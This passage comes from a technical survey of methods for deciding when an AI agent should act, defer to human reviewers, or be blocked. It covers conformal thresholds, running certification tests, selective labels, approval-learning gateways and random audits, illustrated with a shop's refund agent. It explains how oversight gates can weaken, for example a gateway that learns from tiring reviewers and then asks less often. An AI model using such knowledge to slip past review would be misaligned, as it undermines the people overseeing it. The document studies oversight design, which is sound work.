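The procedure is certain to settle only if each change in the threshold leads to a smaller change in the next one. In the shop, a strict threshold means that staff correct more mistakes, so unusual states become rare and the new data support a looser threshold. A looser threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose the threshold would settle at 3%, and each point away from 3% moves the next recommendation half a point to the other side. Starting from 5%, the shop would try 2%, then 3.5%, then 2.75%, gradually approaching 3%. If each point moved the recommendation by one and a half points instead, the shop would go from 4% to 1.5% to 5.25%, with wider swings each time. In that case, moving only halfway to each recommendation would take the shop from 4% to 2.75% and then to about 3.06%, so the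 threshold would settle quickly.

Binny and Dixit compared their method with a single calibration that used the same amount of data. With two simulated vehicles, the single calibration produced no collisions, but its margins were so wide that vehicles sometimes blocked each other, and 90.5% of trips succeeded. Repeated calibration raised that to 96.5%, with collisions in 0.5% of trips. With three vehicles, the single calibration's margins were too narrow, and positions fell outside them 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. Repeated calibration reduced this to 11.0%, or 7.1% if the researchers also retrained the predictor each round. When they continued past the fourth round without retraining, the margins began to change again, so the point where the procedure had stopped was not stable.

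The shop has no guarantee until the threshold settles. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* and offer a method that is safe at every update. The method starts with a margin wide enough to be safe, for example by assuming that a pedestrian may stray 2 metres from the predicted path. After each round, it measures the margin again and adds an allowance equal to the planned change in the car's driving multiplied by a bound on how strongly the pedestrian can react.

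For refunds, the shop might measure an error rate of 1.8% at the current threshold and know that each one-point increase in the threshold adds at most 0.4 percentage points to that rate. If its limit is 3%, it could raise the threshold by up to three points and then measure again. The 0.4 bound is hard to establish, because nothing limits how customers or thieves respond to a new refund rule the way laws of motion limit how far a pedestrian can move in a second.

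Cherenson and Panagou (2026) extend this approach to teams of robots in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*. They score each mission as a whole, so the errors of robots on the same mission can depend on each other in any way. They still need a bound on how much a new margin can change the scores.

### Limiting how far a new agent departs from an old one

If the shift comes from an update to the agent, the developers can often calculate part of it, because they can work out how likely each version is to take each action. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use these probabilities to mix a new agent with an old one whose risk is known to be acceptable. They cap the new agent's probability of each action at $\beta$ times the old one's, and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

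$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\big).$$

Suppose the old agent pays 10% of claims for unopened kettles and defers the rest, while the new one pays 80%. Staff found that 5% of the old agent's payments on these claims were wrong.

| $\beta$ | Pay, after the cap | Defer, after the cap | Claims paid after rescaling | Joint risk |
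|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 2.2% | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 33% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 60% | 3.0% |
| 8 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 4.0% |

A small $\beta$ reproduces the old agent's behavior, and a large one leaves the new agent unconstrained. If the shop limits joint risk to 2%, it can raise $\beta$ to about 1.3, and the agent then pays 40% of these claims. The actual method allows a little less because it reserves part of the limit for the next case.

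Prinster and colleagues start the search from the cautious end and stop at the first $\beta$ whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. If the shop instead estimated the risk at every $\beta$ and chose the highest that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose risk the data happened to underestimate. They prove that with their search, the average loss is at most the limit plus a term that is small if replacing one calibration case barely changes $\beta$. The proof uses exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

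In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecular design task where some sequences are infeasible. Without the cap on infeasible proposals, their share soon rose above 80%. With the cap, their share followed the chosen limit. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit because the model wasted fewer attempts. A shop would need a far stricter limit for refunds.

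A shop would also find the assumptions hard to meet. It needs an old agent that already satisfies the limit and has some chance of taking any action the new one might take. If the old agent never paid a claim above 100, its record has no evidence about such payments. The shop also needs the total probability of each action across all the ways of wording it, but it can't calculate this if the model's token probabilities are hidden.

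The method also assumes that the mix of incoming cases stays stable. An updated agent breaks this assumption when its earlier actions lead it to different states. Treating a whole task as one action would avoid this problem, but the probability ratios of the individual actions multiply. If the new agent is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of twenty actions, the task gets a weight of about 3,300, so a handful of old tasks would determine the result.

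### A running test for each threshold

All of these repairs try to predict or limit the shift. Another option is to keep testing while the agent works. Khosravi and Huo do this in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) for language models that organisations keep training after release. In their example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a rule-based check, for instance on dosage. The model changes every week, so old and new answers aren't exchangeable.

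The software keeps a running total for each of 15 candidate thresholds, starting at 1. After each answer, it looks at every threshold that would have released that answer and multiplies the total by

$$1 - \lambda\,(v - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit, $v$ is 1 if the answer failed the check and 0 if it passed, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number chosen from earlier results. Passes raise the total and failures lower it. If the failure rate at a threshold is at or above the limit, the total can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 600 is at most 1 in 600. Once it does reach 600, the software certifies the threshold. It releases answers using the highest certified threshold, and withholds everything until there is one. The figure of 600 comes from sharing a 2.5% chance of a false certificate among the 15 thresholds.

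With a 5% limit, a pass raises the total by about 0.28% and a failure lowers it by about 5%, so one failure cancels roughly 20 passes. Even a model that never failed would need about 2,300 checked answers to receive its first certificate, or about 6,700 with a 3% limit. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by running the test on older data before release.

This guarantees that, with high probability, selective risk (the failure rate among released answers) never exceeds the limit by more than a margin that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. The guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so the hospital can check its results daily without weakening it.

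Khosravi and Huo replayed eight sets of questions in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics as 480 streams, with a range of limits on the failure rate. Their method stayed within the limit in every stream. A fixed conformal threshold did too, but it withheld every answer in 26 of the 48 combinations of question set and limit. Reweighting by recency or similarity exceeded the limit in 142 streams. On medical exam questions, where the model failed 31.5% of the time, their method released 39.4% of answers under a 20% limit, and 11.4% of those released failed. The streams reuse the same eight question sets, so they are not 480 independent trials.

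When the researchers retrained the model between rounds, the method again kept to the limit in all 100 streams and released at least half of the answers, although the limits were loose, at 15% to 40%. When they put the questions in deliberately awkward orders, the method kept to the limit in all 160 streams but withheld every answer in 9 of 16 settings, so the abstract is wrong to claim that it releases answers in every setting.

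The test needs the checker's verdict on withheld answers as well as released ones. It can certify a higher threshold only from verdicts on answers that this threshold would release and the current one withholds. If the hospital checked only released answers, the guarantee would hold but the threshold could never rise. The verdicts can arrive late, and the hospital can check a random share of answers instead of all of them. Checking one in ten could make the wait ten times longer. For a shop with a 3% limit, that means a wait of up to 67,000 refunds.

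If a checker is fast enough to run before release, the hospital can block every answer that fails and doesn't need the threshold. The method is therefore most useful when verdicts arrive late, as they do from a refund audit. But its guarantee assumes a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. The guarantee also covers only the errors that checker can detect, and a shop's auditors, like its reviewers, will miss some wrong refunds.

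The guarantee also requires that the highest safe threshold not fall after the software certifies a threshold, a condition that matters more for agents. Khosravi and Huo offer a second version for cases where it might fall, which cancels all certificates on a fixed schedule and then takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds to certify thresholds again.

Testing a higher threshold on data collected under the current one works for separate questions, where releasing one answer doesn't change the next question. In a chain of actions, the test uses states the agent reached under the current, stricter threshold. Suppose a shop with a 3% limit on errors has staff check everything until the first certificate arrives. The error rate in these original logs is 1.7%, so the test eventually certifies the higher threshold. The agent then works alone, unusual states build up, and the error rate rises to 3.8%. If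 the software cancels the certificate, staff go back to checking every step, the unusual states disappear, and the test certifies the same threshold again.

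## Learning from outcomes that were never observed

The running test needs verdicts on both the answers the hospital releases and those it withholds. A shop may be unable to get verdicts on the refunds it blocks, because blocking a refund removes the evidence of how it would have turned out. If staff refuse a claim, no bank dispute arrives weeks later to show that the claim was false.

Such data have selective labels, meaning that the shop's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in 2017. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, use bail as an example. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have offended again. A model trained on released defendants therefore estimates the risk among people whom judges chose to release, which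 may differ from the risk among all defendants.

Even when staff approve a proposal and the shop sees how it turned out, the log doesn't show what they would have done alone.

### How much the log leaves open

Suppose staff review 1,000 proposed refunds and block 60. The agent executes the other 940, and 26 of them are wrong. From the log alone, the agent's error rate across all 1,000 proposals could be anywhere from 2.6%, if all 60 blocked refunds were right, to 8.6%, if all 60 were wrong.

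Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. With 10,000 proposals in the same proportions, it is still 2.6% to 8.6%, because its width is the share of proposals that staff blocked. Any unnoticed wrong refunds among the 940 would raise both ends.

The log leaves the reviewers' accuracy just as uncertain:

| Blocked refunds that were really wrong | Agent's error rate | Catch rate | False-refusal rate |
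|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 0% | 6.2% |
| 13 | 3.9% | 33% | 4.9% |
| 40 | 6.6% | 61% | 2.1% |
| 60 | 8.6% | 70% | 0% |

With the costs in the refund example, review is worthwhile only if the catch rate exceeds the false-refusal rate by more than 27.5 percentage points. For that, at least 13 of the 60 blocked refunds must have been wrong, and we can't tell from the log whether they were.

Planting known errors among the requests directly measures how often staff catch errors. If staff catch half of the planted errors, the 26 wrong refunds they let through are probably about half of the agent's errors, which puts the total at about 52, a rate of 5.2%. This works only if staff catch planted errors as often as real ones.

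### Approvals as training labels

When an outcome was never observed, a system can treat the reviewer's verdict as the right answer, though the reviewer can be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn when to ask from a user's behaviour, for instance by automatically approving web searches for someone who always approves them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents a permission system for tool calls and proposes that it learn from users' answers so that it asks less often about similar calls. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe an agent that gains autonomy as it learns the working methods of the person directing it.

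Little can go wrong with a web search, but for riskier actions, a model trained on approvals learns what reviewers allow, which may not be what is right. Suppose 40% of the refunds of some kind are wrong ($q = 0.4$), and the reviewer catches half of those ($s = 0.5$) and refuses 5% of the right ones ($f = 0.05$). The reviewer then approves $(1-f)(1-q) + (1-s)q = 77\%$ of these refunds, although only 60% are right. In Anthropic's trial, testers approved about 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, so a model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would rate such commands as very likely acceptable.

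*Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) gives a detailed method for learning from approvals. A gateway between the agent and its tools learns a function $f(x)$ that represents a supervisor's tolerance for risk. The input $x$ describes the proposed action (the tool, its arguments and its target) and the context, such as the task and the session so far. The supervisor approves with probability $\Phi(f(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability.

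The gateway starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. Each verdict shifts the estimate of $f$ for similar actions. For example, approving a write to a project's source folder makes the gateway more likely to allow a write to the test folder, and refusing a command that deletes a database table makes it less likely to allow one that empties a table. Recent verdicts count for more than old ones.

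For a new action, the gateway has an estimate $\mu$ of the tolerance and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is large if it has seen few similar actions. The predicted chance of approval is approximately

$$\hat p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

The gateway allows the action if $\hat p$ is above a high threshold, blocks it if $\hat p$ is below a low one, and otherwise asks. Suppose the thresholds are 85% and 15%, and $\mu$ is 1.5. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $\hat p$ is 91% and the gateway allows the action. If $\sigma$ is 2, $\hat p$ is 75% and it asks. The gateway also asks when a tool is new to it.

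Ou tested the gateway on 1,500 simulated decisions, repeated with six random seeds. The simulated supervisor grew more trusting over time, with an abrupt change halfway through. In the phase used to tune the thresholds, the gateway decided 68% of actions itself and agreed with the supervisor on 97.3% of those. A version that learned about each tool separately decided every action itself but agreed with the supervisor on only 69%. Over the scored part of the run, the gateway sent the supervisor 508 questions, compared with 940 for a policy of always asking. This is a useful reduction but falls short of Ou's target of approving 85% to 90% of actions automatically.

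The accuracy figures measure agreement with a simulated person whose approvals follow the formula the gateway assumes. No action in the test had an outcome, so the results can't show how many of the allowed actions would have done harm. Ou acknowledges that no public dataset follows one supervisor's decisions as their tolerance changes.

Ou gives recent verdicts more weight and presents this as a version of the idea that agents earn trust over time. This weighting is risky if the supervisor is tiring. In Anthropic's trial, testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session. In a log of approvals, the drop in refusals looks the same as growing trust, so the gateway would request approval less often.

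The gateway also stops learning about a kind of action once it is confident about it. It never asks about that kind of action again, so it can miss a change in the supervisor's tolerance. Ou compared the gateway's questions with the same number asked at random, and the random questions led to slightly better decisions (78.4% compared with 76.5%). Random questions did at least as well whether or not the supervisor's tolerance changed.

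Learning from approvals makes sense where the supervisor's wishes are the standard, such as whether an agent may reorganise someone's own folders. Whether a customer is owed a refund, by contrast, doesn't depend on what staff will tolerate. Predicting approvals is still useful in such cases, because if a reviewer is almost certain to approve, asking is unlikely to change anything and the agent can skip the question. But the agent still has to choose between executing and refusing, and that choice depends on $q$.

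### Differences and agreement between reviewers

Reviewers differ in strictness, and a shop can learn from the differences. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 proposed refunds to Ana and another 1,000 to Ben. Ana blocks 100, and 15 of those she approves are wrong. Ben blocks 40, and 40 of those he approves are wrong. Because the assignment is random, both should have received about the same number of wrong refunds. Ana therefore blocked about 25 more wrong refunds and 35 more right ones than Ben. If each wrong refund loses the shop 200 and each right one blocked loses it 20, her strictness prevents about 5,000 in losses and causes about 700.

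Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that such comparisons don't require knowing the outcome of any blocked case. They do require reviewers to get comparable cases, so the method fails if the shop sends Ana the suspicious claims. The method also gives no information about claims that every reviewer blocks. Ben's log alone puts the agent's error rate between 4% and 8%. Ana's log gives a range of 1.5% to 11.5%, which contains Ben's range and so can't narrow it.

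De-Arteaga and colleagues use agreement between reviewers to fill that gap. Standard corrections for a biased sample assume that every case has some chance of appearing in it. Under selective labels, some never do. For instance, courts in New Hampshire may refuse bail to anyone arrested for murder. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the human decision. This is an ordinary prediction problem, because the log records every decision.
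2. Where people allow a case less than 5% of the time, treat their refusal as the true label.
3. Train the outcome model on these labels together with the observed outcomes, giving more weight to outcomes from kinds of case that people rarely allow.

In the bounds example, suppose 45 of the 60 blocked refunds are of kinds that staff almost always refuse. Counting those 45 as wrong narrows the range for the agent's error rate to between 7.1% and 8.6%. Unlike Ou's gateway, the method never treats an approval as proof that an action was right.

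The researchers tested the method on records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. On the real data, the method made almost no difference to measured accuracy, partly because staff confidently dismissed only a few calls. They then altered the data so that staff dismissed far more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated calls generalised badly to the dismissed ones, and the labels added by the method corrected this.

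The method needs consistent refusals to be correct, and that result assumes they are. If staff always refuse claims without a printed receipt because they all misremember the policy, the agent would learn the same mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave such shared misconceptions to later work.

### Learning from logged rewards

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, use logs of past human decisions that record a reward for the action someone took, but not the right answer or the rewards other actions would have earned. They aim to learn from these logs both what an algorithm should do and which cases to leave to people.

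Suppose staff settled 80 of 100 similar claims with a refund to the card and 20 with store credit, and the shop later recorded what it gained or lost on each. To estimate the result of always giving store credit, the shop counts each of the 20 credit cases five times. If $g(x)$ is the chance of sending case $x$ to a person, the estimated total reward of the combined system is

$$\sum_i \left[g(x_i)\,(r_i - c) + (1-g(x_i))\,\frac{\pi(A_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(A_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i\right].$$

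Here $A_i$ is the action that staff took, $r_i$ is its reward and $c$ is the cost of a person's time. The algorithm chooses that action with probability $\pi$, and staff choose it with probability $\pi_0$. The first term uses the rewards that staff earned, and the second reweights them to match the algorithm's choices.

The combined system earned more than either the algorithm or the people alone in tests on adapted datasets, with simulated and real human responses. Its advantage tended to shrink as the algorithm became more capable.

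The weights work only if staff had some chance of taking every action the algorithm might take. If staff never gave store credit on some kind of claim, $\pi_0$ is zero there and the shop has no outcomes to count. A fixed threshold causes the same problem, because if an agent always refuses claims above some score, its log contains no outcomes from paying them. The shop would have to add some randomness to its rule before it could learn from the agent's own log.

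Gao and colleagues also assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and they note that an expert with extra information would violate this assumption. That is awkward for a deferral rule, since extra information, such as what a customer said on the phone, is often the best reason to involve a person.

Rewards can also leave out a loss. Leitão and colleagues explain that in fraud detection, this scheme gives a declined purchase a reward of zero whether or not it was fraudulent. For refunds, that would leave out the loss of 20 from turning away an honest customer.

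### When staff know something the log omits

In *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, Gao and Yin (2023) allow for missing information by planning for the worst case. Their toy example, adapted to the shop, shows why this matters. Suppose the shop gains 2 by giving store credit to a customer who will shop there again, 1 by giving a card refund to one who won't, and nothing otherwise. Half of the customers will come back, and staff get a hint about which ones from a phone call that nobody logs. They give credit to 80% of the customers who will come back and 20% of the others, and refunds to the rest, for an average gain of 1.2.

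In the log, store credit has an average gain of 1.6, because staff mostly gave it to the right people. A method that relied on this average would give everyone store credit, and its average gain would be 1, less than staff were earning.

Gao and Yin limit how much the hidden information could have influenced staff with $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which the odds of a decision, given everything staff knew, can differ from the odds given the log alone. In the log, the odds of store credit are even. For a returning customer they are really 4 to 1, so $\Gamma$ is 4. With that value, the worst-case gain from always giving credit is 1, and the method leaves the decision to staff.

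The shop can't confirm the value of $\Gamma$ from the log, so it has to rely on its knowledge of how staff work or on other evidence. In this example, any value below 2 gives the wrong answer. At 1.5, the worst case for store credit is 1.33, and the method gives credit to everyone. If $\Gamma$ is too high, the method sends staff cases that the algorithm could handle.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that worst-case weights can be unstable. They instead calculate the lowest and highest average outcome each of two actions could have, and make deferral more likely the more these ranges overlap. In their example, where higher outcomes are better, one action's range is 5 to 15 and the other's is 8 to 18. The ranges share 7 of the 13 points they cover, so deferral scores 0.54. The better-looking action scores higher, at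 0.61, so the policy acts.

On simulated data, their method beat the main alternatives at nearly every assumed strength of hidden information. But its deferral score, like the one in Chow's rule, doesn't depend on how good the person is. A wide overlap shows that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell which action is better, but asking staff helps only if they can tell. The method also assumes that the person who receives the case is the one whose decisions were logged.

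Software can record everything an agent read before it acted, so hidden information is mainly a problem for cases that staff decided, and those are the cases a deferral rule needs to learn from.

### Feedback on executed actions only

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a language model that either answers or abstains, and gets a thumbs up or down only when it answers. The paper's algorithm, ExAUL, keeps a weight for each of many possible confidence thresholds. For each question, it draws a threshold at random according to the weights, and the model answers if its confidence reaches that threshold.

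A verdict on one answer can help evaluate many thresholds. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have allowed that answer, so the verdict applies to all of them. If the model abstains at that confidence, the algorithm learns only that every threshold above 0.8 would have led to abstention. The algorithm draws thresholds at random, so it sometimes tries a low one and finds out whether low-confidence answers are good.

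Lee and colleagues prove that the error rate among released answers exceeds the chosen limit by at most on the order of $\sqrt{\ln H/T}$, for $H$ thresholds and $T$ questions. The questions can come in any order and can depend on earlier answers. With 100 thresholds and 10,000 questions, the expression is about 0.02, so a shop with a 3% limit might need many more cases for a useful guarantee.

The algorithm learns by releasing some doubtful answers, which is acceptable for trivia questions but expensive for payments. The feedback must also be accurate, and a customer who receives a refund they weren't owed is likely to rate the decision positively.

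### Random audits

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives when to accept cases partly to learn from their outcomes. All cases look alike and have the same unknown chance of success, and the decision-maker sees a case's outcome only after accepting it. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is lenient at first and grows stricter as evidence accumulates. Once it rejects a case, it rejects every later one, because rejections provide no new evidence.

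Suppose the shop introduces a new voucher, and the error rate for refunds on it is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. The average chance of error is 15.5%, so paying one claim has an expected loss of 31 and refusing it has an expected loss of 17. A rule that considers one claim at a time refuses them all, so the shop never learns which rate is true. Paying the first 20 claims would almost settle it. If the rate is 30%, paying them adds 920 to the expected loss compared with refusing them. If the rate is 1%, the shop can then pay later claims and avoid a loss of about 18 on each, or 8,900 over 500 claims.

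If the goal is instead the best average over an unlimited future, Wei proves that the policy should always keep some chance of accepting. This is the argument for random audits, in which the shop lets a small random share of blocked actions go ahead and records what happens. If it lets through one in ten, each audited case represents ten blocked actions. The audits give every blocked action some chance of being observed, as the weights in Gao and colleagues' method require.

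But an audit like this costs the most where the shop most needs the information. If half of the 60 blocked refunds are wrong, letting 10 through has an expected loss of 1,000. For account closures, where each mistake costs 2,000, the same audit would have an expected loss of 10,000. For permanent merges of customer records, an audit would be hard to justify however few it let through.

Staff can sometimes find out whether an action would have been correct without executing it, for example by phoning the courier. Suppose they investigate a random 20 of the 60 blocked refunds and find that 12 of the 20 were wrong. The best estimate of the agent's error rate is then 6.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.8% to 7.5%. Investigating is much cheaper than paying the refunds, but it can't reveal every outcome, such as how a customer would have reacted to an email that the agent never sent.

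### When a block removes the rest of the task

If staff block the eighth action in a twenty-action coat exchange, the shop never observes the outcome of that action or of the twelve that would have followed. Suppose staff block one action in each of 100 out of 1,000 such exchanges. That is only 0.5% of the actions, but it leaves the outcomes of 10% of the exchanges unknown. If 26 of the other 900 exchanges fail, the agent's failure rate without the blocks would have been between 2.6% and 12.6%. If the agent finishes a blocked exchange by another route, the shop learns only how that route turned out.

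The shop can still compare strict and lenient reviewers by assigning whole exchanges to them at random and looking at the final results. It can't assign single actions at random, because Ana's refusal at one step changes what Ben sees at the next. From whole exchanges, the shop learns whether stricter review gives better results overall, but not which refusals mattered. If reviewers consistently refuse a step, the shop can label that step as wrong, but it still can't tell how the rest of the exchange would have turned out.

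Learning from logged rewards extends in principle to sequences of actions, but the weights multiply across steps. If staff would have chosen the agent's action 80% of the time at each of twenty steps, only about one logged exchange in 87 matches the agent's actions at every step, and that exchange gets a weight of about 87. Joshi and colleagues avoid these weights by modelling how patients respond to treatment. Their records came from clinicians who chose every treatment, so the model never had to predict the result of an action that a reviewer had always blocked.

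The error from hidden information also compounds over a sequence of decisions. If staff appear equally likely to choose either of two actions at each step and $\Gamma$ is 1.5, the true weight of a step could be 25% higher than the estimate. Over ten steps these errors multiply, so the true weight of the whole sequence could be about nine times the estimate. The methods of Gao and Yin and of Li and colleagues address single decisions, so a shop could apply them most safely to a choice that ends the task.

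The limit that Lee and colleagues prove partly applies to actions, because it holds even when earlier answers affect later questions. It would cap the share of executed actions that are wrong, provided that each action is judged before the next one. But the algorithm evaluates every threshold on the states the agent actually reached, which doesn't show whether a stricter threshold would have kept the agent out of bad states.

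Random audits extend most directly to exchanges with several blocked actions, but the shop has to choose whole exchanges for audit rather than single blocks. If it lets each blocked action through with a 10% chance, an exchange with three blocks runs to the end once in 1,000 times, compared with once in ten if the shop decides at the start. In a live audit, the shop bears every loss that the released actions cause. It could instead run the audited exchanges in a copy of its database, where a wrong merge does no damage, but simulated customers would have to supply the replies.
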